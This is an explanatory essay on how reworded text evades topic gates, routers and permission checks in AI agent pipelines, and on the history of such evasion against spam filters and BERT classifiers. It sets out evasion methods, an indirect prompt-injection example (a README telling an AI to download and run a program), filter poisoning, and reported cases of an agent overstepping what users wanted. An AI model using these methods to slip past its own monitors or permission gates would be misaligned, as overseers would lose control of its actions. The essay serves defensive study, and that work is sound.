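# Lexical camouflage: how disguised wording defeats topic-based routing and permission gates in AI agent pipelines

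## How a topic gate decides, and how wording can mislead it

Lexical camouflage gets a text past an automatic check by changing its vocabulary while keeping its effect. The check sorts texts by what they appear to be about, and the disguised text appears to be about something else. Spammers were doing this to spam filters in 2004. It matters more now because companies let large language models read mail, search files and carry out tasks, and often rely on a topic check to decide what those models may act on.

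Here, a gate is any component that reads a text and decides whether it may pass or what actions it may trigger. A router decides which model, agent or tool will handle the text. Either one is a topic gate if its decision depends on what the text appears to be about.

### One request, start to finish

An AI agent is a language model with tools, so it can send an email or run a program as well as answer a question. The agent pipeline is all the software between the user's request and the finished action. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the usual loop. A planner splits the user's goal into steps, the model picks a tool, the tool runs, and the result goes into the agent's working memory. The loop repeats until the goal is met, the budget runs out or the model refuses. Many agents also have a retriever, which searches a store of documents and adds relevant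 passages to the model's input.

Suppose a bank gives its staff such an assistant, and an employee asks it to summarise this week's complaints about card fees and mail the summary to the branch manager.

The request first reaches a topic gate. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, the manual for one such gate, gives the example of a bank that does not want its assistant giving investment advice. The bank defines the topic in up to 200 characters and may add up to five sample phrases, such as a question about whether to invest in gold. A request about card fees falls outside that definition, so it passes.

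Then a router picks a model. Summarising is easy, so a cheap model will do. If the employee had asked whether a contract was valid, the router might have picked a stronger one. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) note in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* that operators often use a fixed rule to send medical, legal, financial and security questions to a better model, however simple the question looks. That rule works only when the router identifies the topic correctly.

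Next the retriever fetches the complaints, which nobody at the bank wrote. The model also reads descriptions of what each tool does and how to call it, and an outside supplier may have written those. agentgateway (2026), which makes software that sits between agents and their tools, lists a checkpoint just before the model runs, where a gate can inspect messages, context and tool definitions together.

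Finally, the model proposes sending the text to an address, and a permission gate checks the proposal before it runs. In an example from Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an email agent must not write to people outside the company, so the gate reads the recipient's address in the proposed call and denies the call if the address is external. The branch manager is internal, so the email goes out.

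A gate may have to classify at least four kinds of text: the request, the retrieved documents, the tool descriptions and the proposed action. Not every system checks all of them, and text that no gate checks needs no disguise. Microsoft's Foundry documentation gives the example of an agent that scans user requests and final answers for violent content, but not its tool calls or what the tools return. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, count 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, and point out that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed.

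Wording does not affect the address rule, but it does affect many other gates at the same point. *AgentTrust*, a 2026 paper on checking agents' actions, observes that Llama Guard, a widely used content classifier, judges a command that erases a whole disk by the surrounding text rather than by the fact that the erasure is irreversible. The paper proposes a checker that looks at the action instead.

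### Words, distances and judges

The simplest gate is a list of blocked words and phrases. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes one that holds up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each and blocks on an exact match. A slightly more complex version gives every word a weight and adds up the weights, as the classic spam filters did. Both are lexical gates, which decide based on the words present. If the bank's list includes "shares", the gate will block a question about which shares to buy, but also a message about an employee who shares a file.

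Embedding similarity is meant to depend less on particular words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The gate stores embeddings of a few reference texts and compares each new text's embedding with them, usually by cosine similarity. This measure treats two embeddings as arrows and calculates how closely they point in the same direction. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. For texts like these, the result generally falls between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (same direction).

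Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first rising with talk of investing and the second with talk of household matters. Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabeled numbers. The bank's reference text on investing sits at (1, 0). An employee's plain question about whether a customer should buy shares sits at (4, 3), an arrow of length 5, so its similarity to the reference text is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If the employee asks the same thing in terms of rainy days and jam jars, the embedding moves to (3, 4) and the similarity drops to 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. A gate that blocks questions scoring 0.7 or above would stop the plain version and let the reworded one through.

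This is close to how deployed software works. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source router in which an embedding rule fires when the input's similarity to the closest reference text reaches a set threshold. The router also offers keyword rules and trained classifiers, and an operator can combine them with AND, OR and NOT. Routers that use embeddings are called "semantic routers", and *When to Reason* (2025) defines semantic routing as routing by the meaning of the input rather than by explicit keywords. That is the aim, but an embedding is still computed from the words, so different wording can change it.

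The third kind of gate is a language model that acts as a judge. It receives an instruction, a written policy and the text, and estimates the probability that the text violates the policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets up the task this way. Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can change it without retraining the judge. An ordinary trained classifier, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, is never given the policy. It has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples.

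The judge may be the hardest to fool with vocabulary, but judges are slow and use a lot of computing power. In some of its launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total computing power on this kind of safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it therefore runs small, fast classifiers first to pick out relevant content, and the judge reviews only that. This is sensible, but a text that the small classifier files under another subject never reaches the judge. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the judge.

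Embedding gates, trained neural classifiers and judges are all semantic gates, since each decides from a learned representation of meaning.

### Where to set the bar

Most of these gates score each input and fire when the score is above a threshold that somebody has to choose. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives (harmless inputs that the gate stops) but more false negatives (harmful inputs that it lets pass), and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the scores separate harmful from harmless inputs perfectly, which they rarely do. Liu and colleagues suggest that a detector of hostile prompts might fire at 0.65 on a public chatbot and only at 0.9 on an internal tool, where false positives would mostly affect the company's own staff.

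Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user before running most commands, and users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A language model now acts as the permission gate, following written rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a quick first pass, instructed to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' real work. A slower second pass, which reviewed only what the first had flagged, cut that to 0.4%. But it also let through more of the actions that should have been blocked. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. Seventeen per cent of 52 is only about nine cases, so the exact figure is unreliable, but an increase is what one would expect.

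In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge, a semantic gate, identified the danger but gave too much weight to something the user had said earlier and treated it as consent. These misses occurred without an attack.

Embedding gates can miss far more. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) tested ways of spotting requests that fall outside an assistant's job, such as asking a healthcare-policy bot to write Python code. On 17,201 test pairs, 97% of the requests flagged by a plain cosine-similarity gate were off-topic, but the gate caught only 42% of all off-topic requests. A classifier trained for the task caught 99%, but GPT-4o wrote both the training and test data, which inflated the classifier's score. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts from a different source, the same classifier caught 68%.

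Operators do adjust a gate's threshold when they know what kind of attack to expect. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) presents an embedding-based gate that did well in general but badly against DrAttack, a method that produces attack prompts with a particular structure. The DrAttack prompts all received nearly identical scores, so moving the threshold from just above that cluster to just below it takes the gate from missing nearly all of them to catching nearly all. The paper recommends cutting the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 when an operator suspects such prompts, and sending borderline cases to a person or a slower judge. A threshold of 0.03 will presumably stop many harmless texts as well.

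### What counts as lexical camouflage

In lexical camouflage, someone changes the vocabulary of an input and the gate gives the new version a different label, but the effect on the system or person behind the gate stays the same. If *g* is the gate's label and *e* is the effect, the disguise turns a text *x* into *x′* such that *g*(*x′*) ≠ *g*(*x*) while *e*(*x′*) = *e*(*x*).

People tend to forget to check whether a disguised request still has its intended effect once it passes the gate. The bank employee with the jam jars may get past the gate and receive only tips on storing jam. An experiment that only counts changed labels can show that the gate is fragile, which is worth knowing, but not that a harmful request would get through with its meaning intact.

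Disguised wording can mislead a gate in two directions. A writer can hide a restricted topic by replacing its words or by surrounding them with many more words from an innocent topic. A writer can also add words from a restricted topic so that the gate fires on a text it should have let through, which is called over-triggering. An attacker might want the gate to fire because this can leave a message undelivered, make a scanner refuse to read a file, or cause the system to hand the request to a weaker model.

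People confuse lexical camouflage with several other tricks, including encoding. Encoding tricks change how a text is written but not its vocabulary, for example by swapping letters for lookalikes or turning the whole message into a code that the model can decode. Gates have specific remedies for some of these tricks. The router that Liu and colleagues describe can compare three-letter fragments instead of whole words, so that a misspelt keyword still matches. This doesn't help against a correctly spelt word from a different subject.

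A jailbreak tries to make the answering model ignore its safety training, and there may be no gate to get past. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) rightly treats the robustness of the router as a separate problem from the robustness of the models behind it, since an input can mislead the router while the answering model behaves as its makers intended.

The security group Blue41 describes jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method, with uses ranging from phishing to data theft. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material the agent will read while working, such as an email or a web page, rather than sending them to the agent directly. The agent then follows them. Dehghantanha gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to find a popular project and set it up. An attacker has added a line to the project's README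 file telling the AI to download and run a program, and the assistant does so. Such an attack can also use camouflage. If a gate scans incoming documents for text that looks like orders to an AI, the attacker has a reason to word the orders as something else.

A topic gate can also misroute a request that nobody has disguised. *Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the complete transcript of "the strategy call with the executives". The router scored a financial data tool at 0.337 and the tool that held meeting transcripts at 0.276, because "strategy" and "executives" were closer to the first tool's description, which mentions Congress and lobbying. The paper corrects this by training on past successes. This is the same error that camouflage causes, though this user would have been glad to rephrase. Honest mistakes of this kind show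 an attacker what wording could mislead the gate.

### Whether the attacker can practise

How hard it is to mislead a gate depends a good deal on what the attacker can find out. A chatbot user can learn by trial and error. The topic gate that AWS describes returns a blocked message when it detects a denied topic, so anyone who rewords a question can see at once whether the new wording worked. Operators can limit the number of attempts. Claude Code, for example, stops and brings in the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

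An attacker who emails a poisoned message to a stranger gets no report of whether the gate there passed it, and so has to get the wording right without testing it on that gate. But the attacker can practise on a similar system. Shafran and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the router and its settings from one who knows only a substitute, tunes the input on that, and sends it to the real target without a trial. They found that the second kind of attack can also work. Substitutes are easy to get, since the code of vLLM Semantic Router is public and anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The attacker still lacks the operator's own topic list and thresholds.

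## Spam filters and the addition of legitimate words

The first topic gate most people came across was a spam filter. A message is spam because someone sent it in bulk to people who had not asked for it, whatever its topic. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, an early test of such filters, makes this point and adds that sorting by content works anyway, because spam has a distinctive style and often deals with subjects that are rare in ordinary mail. The filter therefore uses subject and style as a stand-in for bulk mailing, so a spammer can change the wording and still send the same offer to the same people.

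### Word weights and a threshold

In the early 2000s the most popular method for these filters was naive Bayes. It starts from mail that people have already labelled as spam or legitimate, and counts how often each word occurs in each pile. For a new message, let *X*₁ to *X*ₙ record which of the *n* words in the filter's vocabulary are present. The method is naive because it assumes that, within each pile, words occur independently of one another. This lets the filter multiply their probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

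log [*P*(spam | *X*) / *P*(legit | *X*)] = log [*P*(spam) / *P*(legit)] + Σᵢ log [*P*(*X*ᵢ | spam) / *P*(*X*ᵢ | legit)]

The left side is the log odds that the message is spam. The first term on the right is a constant, because it depends only on how much of the incoming mail is spam. Each remaining term concerns one word. Absent words also contribute, so the filter can add to this constant the total that all the words would contribute if absent, and give each word a weight equal to the difference its presence makes. The score is then the constant plus the weights of the words in the message, and the filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. A word's weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail.

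Suppose the logarithms are to base 2, so that a weight of 1 doubles the odds of spam. Suppose also that half of all mail is spam, which makes the constant zero if absent words are ignored. The filter blocks any message that scores above 3, or odds of 8 to 1. An advertisement contains "pills", which is 16 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail (+4), "discount", which is four times as common (+2), and "order", which is twice as common (+1). Its score is 7, or odds of 128 to 1, so the filter blocks it. The spammer adds a line with "meeting" and "attached", each four times as common in legitimate mail (−2 each), and "Thursday", which is twice as common there (−1). The score drops to 2, or odds of 4 to 1, and the message passes.

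In a good word attack, a spammer adds legitimate words to a message to get it past a filter. The filter adds up the scores of individual words without checking whether they are related, so enough innocent words, such as "Thursday", can outweigh any number of incriminating ones, such as "pills". The spammer can easily do this without weakening the message, because the recipient can still read the offer and ignore the words added in the last line.

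### The Hotmail experiment

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many legitimate words a spammer would need to add to get a message past a filter. They trained their filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, which Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of that month. Each filter had weights for nearly 290,000 features, including words and details of the message headers.

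One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which in this case is the same as logistic regression. Both add up word weights and compare the sum with a threshold. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight from that word's own counts, while maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together until the sum predicts the labels as well as possible.

To compare naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters, Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. That rate would be too high for a real inbox, but some of the 10% was due to users mislabelling their mail, and a brief trial at 5% left the filters easier to fool. At 10%, maximum entropy missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 would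 therefore get half of the blocked spam through.

A spammer who gets no feedback from the filter has to guess which words it associates with legitimate mail. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already padded so many messages with them. Common English words helped, but it generally took between 850 and 2,100 of them. The best guesses were words that are frequent in ordinary writing and rare in spam. Spammers can't easily read other people's mail, so Lowd and Meek looked for them by comparing a public archive of spam with news articles, Usenet posts and general English. Adding 112 of these words got half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, and 149 got half past a maximum entropy filter.

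These two figures make the attack look slightly easier than it would be. The 112 words that beat naive Bayes came from Reuters articles of 1987, but beating maximum entropy with that source took 735. The 149 words that beat maximum entropy came from Usenet posts of 1992, and beating naive Bayes with those took 257. Without feedback, a spammer would not know which source suited the filter. Lowd and Meek also calculated the counts from typical word weights and did not send altered messages through the filters.

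A spammer with an account at the mail provider can send test messages and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek simulated this with messages so close to the filter's threshold that adding a single word could change whether they were blocked. A quick search stopped once it had found enough good words, while a thorough one went on to look for the strongest. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

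| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Quick search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Thorough search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail, yet nine words were enough to defeat it. On the rescaled measure, the strongest good word in the naive Bayes filter had a weight of −0.13, so a spammer would need at least eight words of that strength to reach −1. The strongest in the maximum entropy filter had a weight of −0.63, so a spammer would need only two. The average negative weights were almost identical, at −0.024 and −0.023. A spammer who can test words will find the extreme weights, which guessing would mostly miss. The maximum entropy filter probably gets some of its accuracy from these weights, since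 it relies heavily on the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail, and that works well as long as nobody chooses those words on purpose.

Lowd and Meek trained the maximum entropy filter with a stricter limit on large weights. Attacks then took 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. An even stricter limit would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail.

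### What a test message costs

Finding those nine words took nearly 69,000 test messages. Whether that is too many depends on how the spammer uses the list. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but think even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

In *Adversarial Learning*, a companion work, Lowd and Meek prove a more general result about filters that add up word weights. A spammer who has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes can use test messages to find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the problem's size, so a large vocabulary gives little protection.

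The obvious defense is to cut off the attacker's feedback. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, tried such an attack on it in 2004. By sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he found a small set of words that could get spam through. But he relied on an image in each message, loaded from his own server, to detect when the message was opened, so a mail program that doesn't load remote images stops the attack. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published attacks and judged them "real, but either impractical or defeatable". Cutting off feedback is harder at a public mail service, where a spammer can open an account and see which messages reach the inbox.

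Paul Graham, who helped popularise Bayesian filters, had raised a different objection in 2002. The most innocent words in anyone's mail are the names of friends and the terms of their work, which differ from person to person and which spammers don't know. Lowd and Meek's experiment does not refute this, because they trained one filter for all users. The industry has since moved towards the kind of filter they tested. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the defence against industrial spam shifted to classifiers trained on mail pooled from many customers, with the largest providers setting the standard in practice. Pooling gives up much of the protection Graham had in mind, though an operator who sees everyone's mail will presumably notice a new trick sooner.

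Testing has also become easier to automate. Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, describes a $6,000 criminal kit that tests scam emails against spam filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they get through, so the buyer doesn't need to understand how filters weight words.

### Misspelling and retraining

Spammers also disguised words that filters associated with spam. Even if "Viagra" has a large positive weight, "vi@gra" has none until the filter has seen it in training. After that, the misspelling may count against a message even more than the correct spelling did, because it rarely appears in legitimate email. Graham-Cumming explains in *Pseudo-words for spam detection in an unmodified Naive Bayesian Text Classifier* that POPFile deliberately used this effect by detecting disguised spellings and passing the classifier an artificial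 word that meant "disguised spelling found here". Such artificial words, together with better code for reading emails, raised POPFile's accuracy to over 99.8%.

Retraining also worked against good words. Lowd and Meek added up to 100 words to each spam message from lists of 1,000 good words that their searches had found. Naive Bayes then blocked 63% less spam with the quick list and 87% less with the thorough one, while maximum entropy blocked over 99% less with either. They then retrained the filters with another 5,000 messages, in which the spam carried added words, and duplicated these messages to give them more influence. Because words that spammers overuse stop indicating legitimate mail, both filters afterwards blocked about as much attacked spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before. The worst result was a loss of 0.15%.

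Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists of good words. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, also found that retraining helped in their tests. Once the training spam contained 30 good words per altered message, adding good words to new spam even made it easier to catch. But they point out that this works only if the new spam contains the same good words as the training spam.

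More recent filters have a similar limit. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, sent altered text messages from a new SIM card so that filters could not rely on the sender's reputation. All the messaging apps and spam-detection services they tested could be manipulated. When they trained their own filters on altered messages, the filters became robust to the same kind of change but remained vulnerable to others, such as replacing letters with lookalikes. Combining several differently built filters helped most, especially when a minority of votes was enough to flag a message, but this also blocked more legitimate messages.

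Disguised spellings also work against neural filters. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, inserted stray characters into the words that most strongly marked emails as spam. The accuracy of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model they had trained as a spam filter, fell from 97% to 64%. About half the test mail was legitimate, so most of the altered spam must have got through. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, describe attackers now breaking up words with invisible characters, so the reader sees nothing odd.

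### Judging a message in pieces

Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a defence that would work without examples of the attack. Their filter divides each email into segments and treats the email as spam if any segment is spam. The probability that the whole email is legitimate is the product of the probabilities that each segment is:

*P*(email legit) = *P*(segment 1 legit) × *P*(segment 2 legit) × …

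In the pills example, the advertisement alone has odds of 128 to 1, so the probability that it is legitimate is 1/129, or about 0.8%. The added line scores −5, which makes it about 97% likely to be legitimate. The product of these two probabilities is about 0.75%, and no amount of innocent text in the second segment can raise it above 1/129.

Deciding where to cut an email is difficult. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four methods on 36,674 emails in order of arrival, training on one batch and testing on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in each test batch and measured recall, the share of all spam that the filter caught. They held precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, at 90%.

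Naive Bayes caught 98% of the spam before legitimate words were added and 50% after. Only half of the spam carried added words, so this is about what one would expect if every altered message got through. Recall for logistic regression without segments fell from 99% to 57%. Splitting each email in the middle worked better, with recall falling from 97% to 67%, but a spammer can defeat this by scattering good words throughout the message, which reduced recall to 51%.

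The most successful method ignored position and sorted the words into three groups by whether they leaned towards spam, towards legitimate mail or neither way. Added good words all fall into the legitimate group, where they cannot offset words in the other groups. Recall fell only from 96% to 93%. On ordinary mail, the method caught slightly less spam than plain logistic regression.

Jorgensen and colleagues tried a filter that ignored good words. It was immune to the attack but never caught more than 72% of the spam, because good words help a filter recognise honest mail. Sorting the words was not a complete defence either. When the attacker knew the training mail and the filter's vocabulary exactly, and added every good word in that vocabulary, recall fell to 74% and precision to 77%. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all their filters defeated at that point, although few spammers would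 know so much.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game. Their method first estimates the spammer's best way of altering messages to get past the existing filter, then builds a new filter that is the best response to those alterations. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, this filtered spam better than ordinary classifiers did. But the model assumes that the spammer knows the original filter completely, always makes the best move and has no idea that the filter has changed. Lowd and Meek call these assumptions unrealistic. The last one seems especially doubtful, since a spammer whose messages stop arriving is likely to notice.

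### When the spammer supplies the training mail

Spammers also write much of the mail used for retraining. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) exploited this to attack SpamBayes, a filter downloaded more than 700,000 times. Their attacker sends messages filled with ordinary words. When the filter is retrained with these messages labeled as spam, it gives those words higher spam scores and starts blocking legitimate mail that contains them. The attacker causes this over-triggering deliberately, and the aim may be to annoy people until they turn the filter off.

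With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, or 1%, SpamBayes misclassified so much legitimate mail that Nelson and colleagues thought most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter. They acknowledge that the 1% figure is somewhat misleading, because each attack message contained up to a whole dictionary. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined. An operator who checked message length would probably notice the attack, though Nelson and colleagues think an attacker could adapt to such checks.

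A more selective version of the attack needs fewer words. A contractor who wants a customer to miss a competitor's bid could send the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to include, such as the competitor's name and products. In a test with 300 attack messages and 20 target emails, guessing 30% of the words in each target changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

To screen messages before training on them, Nelson and colleagues proposed comparing the errors of small filters trained with and without each message. In a preliminary test, this method identified every dictionary-filled message and wrongly rejected no ordinary spam. It could not detect the selective attack, because that attack targets an email that has not arrived yet, so its effect does not show in existing mail.

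Poisoning a filter to let spam through seems to be harder. Graham-Cumming tried to dilute the evidence against spam words by flooding a filter with one-word spam messages, each a different made-up word. He needed 341,700 of them to get an extra 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered.

Operators still have good reason to retrain, since a filter that is never retrained remains open to the attacks in the table above, but they have to check the mail they train on. Large providers are probably harder to attack this way, because 1% of their training mail is far more than 101 messages.

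### Spam written by language models

Lowd and Meek considered detecting good word attacks by looking for lists of unrelated words. They rejected the idea because a spammer could hide the list in plausible text, perhaps by having a language model write sentences around the words, though this was a remote possibility in 2005. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimated that language models wrote at least 51% of spam in April 2025.

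That estimate comes from emails that the security company Barracuda had already detected, so it doesn't measure how much machine-written spam gets through. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers' strategies have not changed and that they mostly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, which makes spam harder to detect. Shein (2025) reports in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that another of the researchers, Asaf Cidon, sees no cause for worry as long as such spam consists of text.

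Laboratory results are less reassuring, but they depend heavily on what the filter was trained on. Hotoğlu and colleagues trained six neural filters on the Enron collection, an old set of emails, and tested them on 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails that an AI had written. Five of the filters caught less than 8% of the spam, and their overall accuracy was between 32% and 46%, worse than random guessing. The sixth, DistilBERT, caught 98% of the spam but also flagged more than half of the legitimate emails, so its overall accuracy was 71%. The other five filters' low accuracy suggests that what they had learned from Enron's mail didn't help them tell the new spam from legitimate email, and it is probably a poor guide to how a commercial filter trained on this year's mail would perform.

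Studies of phishing, meaning emails that trick people into giving away passwords or money, similarly disagree about how well detectors catch machine-written messages. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) summarises several studies. In one, detectors trained on human-written phishing lost accuracy on versions written by language models. In another, an automatic phishing generator evaded business filters 99% of the time in its author's own tests. By contrast, *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites a detector designed for machine-written phishing, which caught 98.96% of it. Another detector it cites was trained only on older phishing and harmless mail and still scored 91% on F1, a measure combining precision and recall, though on just 333 machine-written emails. Detectors can evidently learn to recognise machine-written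 phishing, but older detectors may not already do so.

The good word attack has returned in a form that hides the added words from the reader. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails since April that contain hidden harmless text, a practice called text salting. The recipient sees an ordinary message from a shop, while the filter also processes the hidden text. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых*, relays Barracuda's explanation that conventional mail gateways have long been able to detect such text, but most newer AI-based tools treat all the text in an email alike, whether or not a person can see it. Barracuda sells email security and counted only attacks that it detected, so its figure does not measure how often the attack succeeds. The weakness it describes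 is still plausible, because a filter that represents the meaning of an email can include the hidden text in that meaning.

A filter can also count hidden content itself as evidence. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on more than a year of observation, found such content far more often in spam and other malicious email than in legitimate mail. Barracuda recommends comparing what the recipient sees with the source code, and checking the sender and links as well. It also warns that generative AI makes hidden text easy to produce and highly varied. This variety weakens retraining, which worked for Lowd and Meek because spammers kept reusing the same words.

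## Synonym substitution against neural text classifiers

The spam filters that good word attacks defeat give each word a fixed weight, but neural classifiers do not. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, the numbers that represent a word depend on the words around it, so "shares" has different representations in a question about investing and a sentence about sharing a file. Developers then train BERT further on labelled examples for a particular task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Ideally, the resulting classifier judges a text by its meaning.

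However, this training only rewards the classifier for matching the labels. If nearly every review containing "riveting" is positive, the classifier can get those reviews right from that word alone, without learning to use the rest of the sentence. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The shortcut also works on the usual test, because the test reviews come from the same source as the training reviews, but it fails when somebody expresses the same opinion in other words.

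### Two attacks on BERT

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that replaces influential words with synonyms until a classifier's label changes. It estimates each word's influence by removing the word and measuring the change in the classifier's confidence, and it automatically checks the altered text for grammar and similarity to the original. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used a second copy of BERT to generate the replacements, so that they would fit the sentence better.

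Both groups attacked BERT classifiers on samples of 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives Li and colleagues' figures for both programs.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after TextFooler | Words changed | Accuracy after BERT-Attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, real or fake | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 157 | 95.6% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 5.1% | 4.1% |
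| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| AG's News, four topics | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 10.6% | 15.4% |

BERT-Attack changed roughly six to ten words per text, even in articles of almost 900 words. Li and colleagues conclude that the classifier tends to rely on only a few words in long texts. Jin and colleagues ran a control experiment that supports this. BERT still labelled 81% of the news items correctly when they replaced the same share of words but picked them at random. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) likewise found that well-trained classifiers usually withstand random substitutions, although almost every text has a close variant, made by some combination of substitutions, that fools them. The maximum entropy spam filter had a similar weakness, since its few extreme weights mattered little until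 a spammer searched for them.

AG's News is the closest of these tasks to a topic gate, and fooling its classifiers required changing the largest share of words. TextFooler's altered news items were also less similar to their originals (0.57 on an embedding measure) than its altered film-review sentences (0.65), which were half as long. This is likely because the words that reveal a topic are often names and technical terms, which have few true synonyms. If so, disguising a topic changes a text's meaning more than disguising an opinion does.

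Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label real news as fake but much harder to make it label fake news as real. An operator who knows only the overall accuracy under attack can't tell which error is more likely.

Both programs also need the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. TextFooler used an average of 357 queries per news item and BERT-Attack used 213. A gate that only passes or blocks a text gives the attacker less information, and practising on a substitute classifier was only partly effective. When Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that had fooled one classifier and ran them through two others, those two classifiers still labelled 75% to 90% of the reviews correctly.

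### Did the meaning survive?

Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 altered film-review sentences, and the labels matched those of the originals 92% of the time. Judges also rated how similar the altered sentences were to the originals, with 1 for similar and 0.5 for ambiguous, and the average was 0.91. In Li and colleagues' test, people labelled 91% of original IMDB reviews correctly and 85% of altered ones. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, their accuracy fell from 90% on the original text to 70% on the altered text. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of words the two sentences had shared.

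Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argue that asking people whether two sentences are similar is too lenient, because they may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. Their study asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the meaning had survived. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure" and below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues think a successful attack should score. In one of their examples, a "riveting" film and "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling" film and "surprisingly sappy motorbike", so a classifier that calls the second version negative is arguably right. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) similarly found that most attack methods fooled classifiers, but often with unnatural language and without properly preserving the original label.

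Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler's search again with stricter rules. They allowed only very close synonyms, required the whole text to keep almost the same embedding, and added a grammar checker. People now generally agreed that the altered text kept its meaning, but the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. The synonym rule made the most difference, and without it the success rate rose to 53–87%.

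This is a serious objection to the figures in the table, at least for TextFooler. Morris and colleagues did not test BERT-Attack, which changes fewer words, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes proposes antonyms or irrelevant words. The stricter rules probably reject many good rewordings, since few paraphrases have almost the same embedding as the original. A skilled writer who can recast whole sentences might therefore exceed the 5% to 15% range, and Morris and colleagues do not establish how well BERT would classify careful paraphrases.

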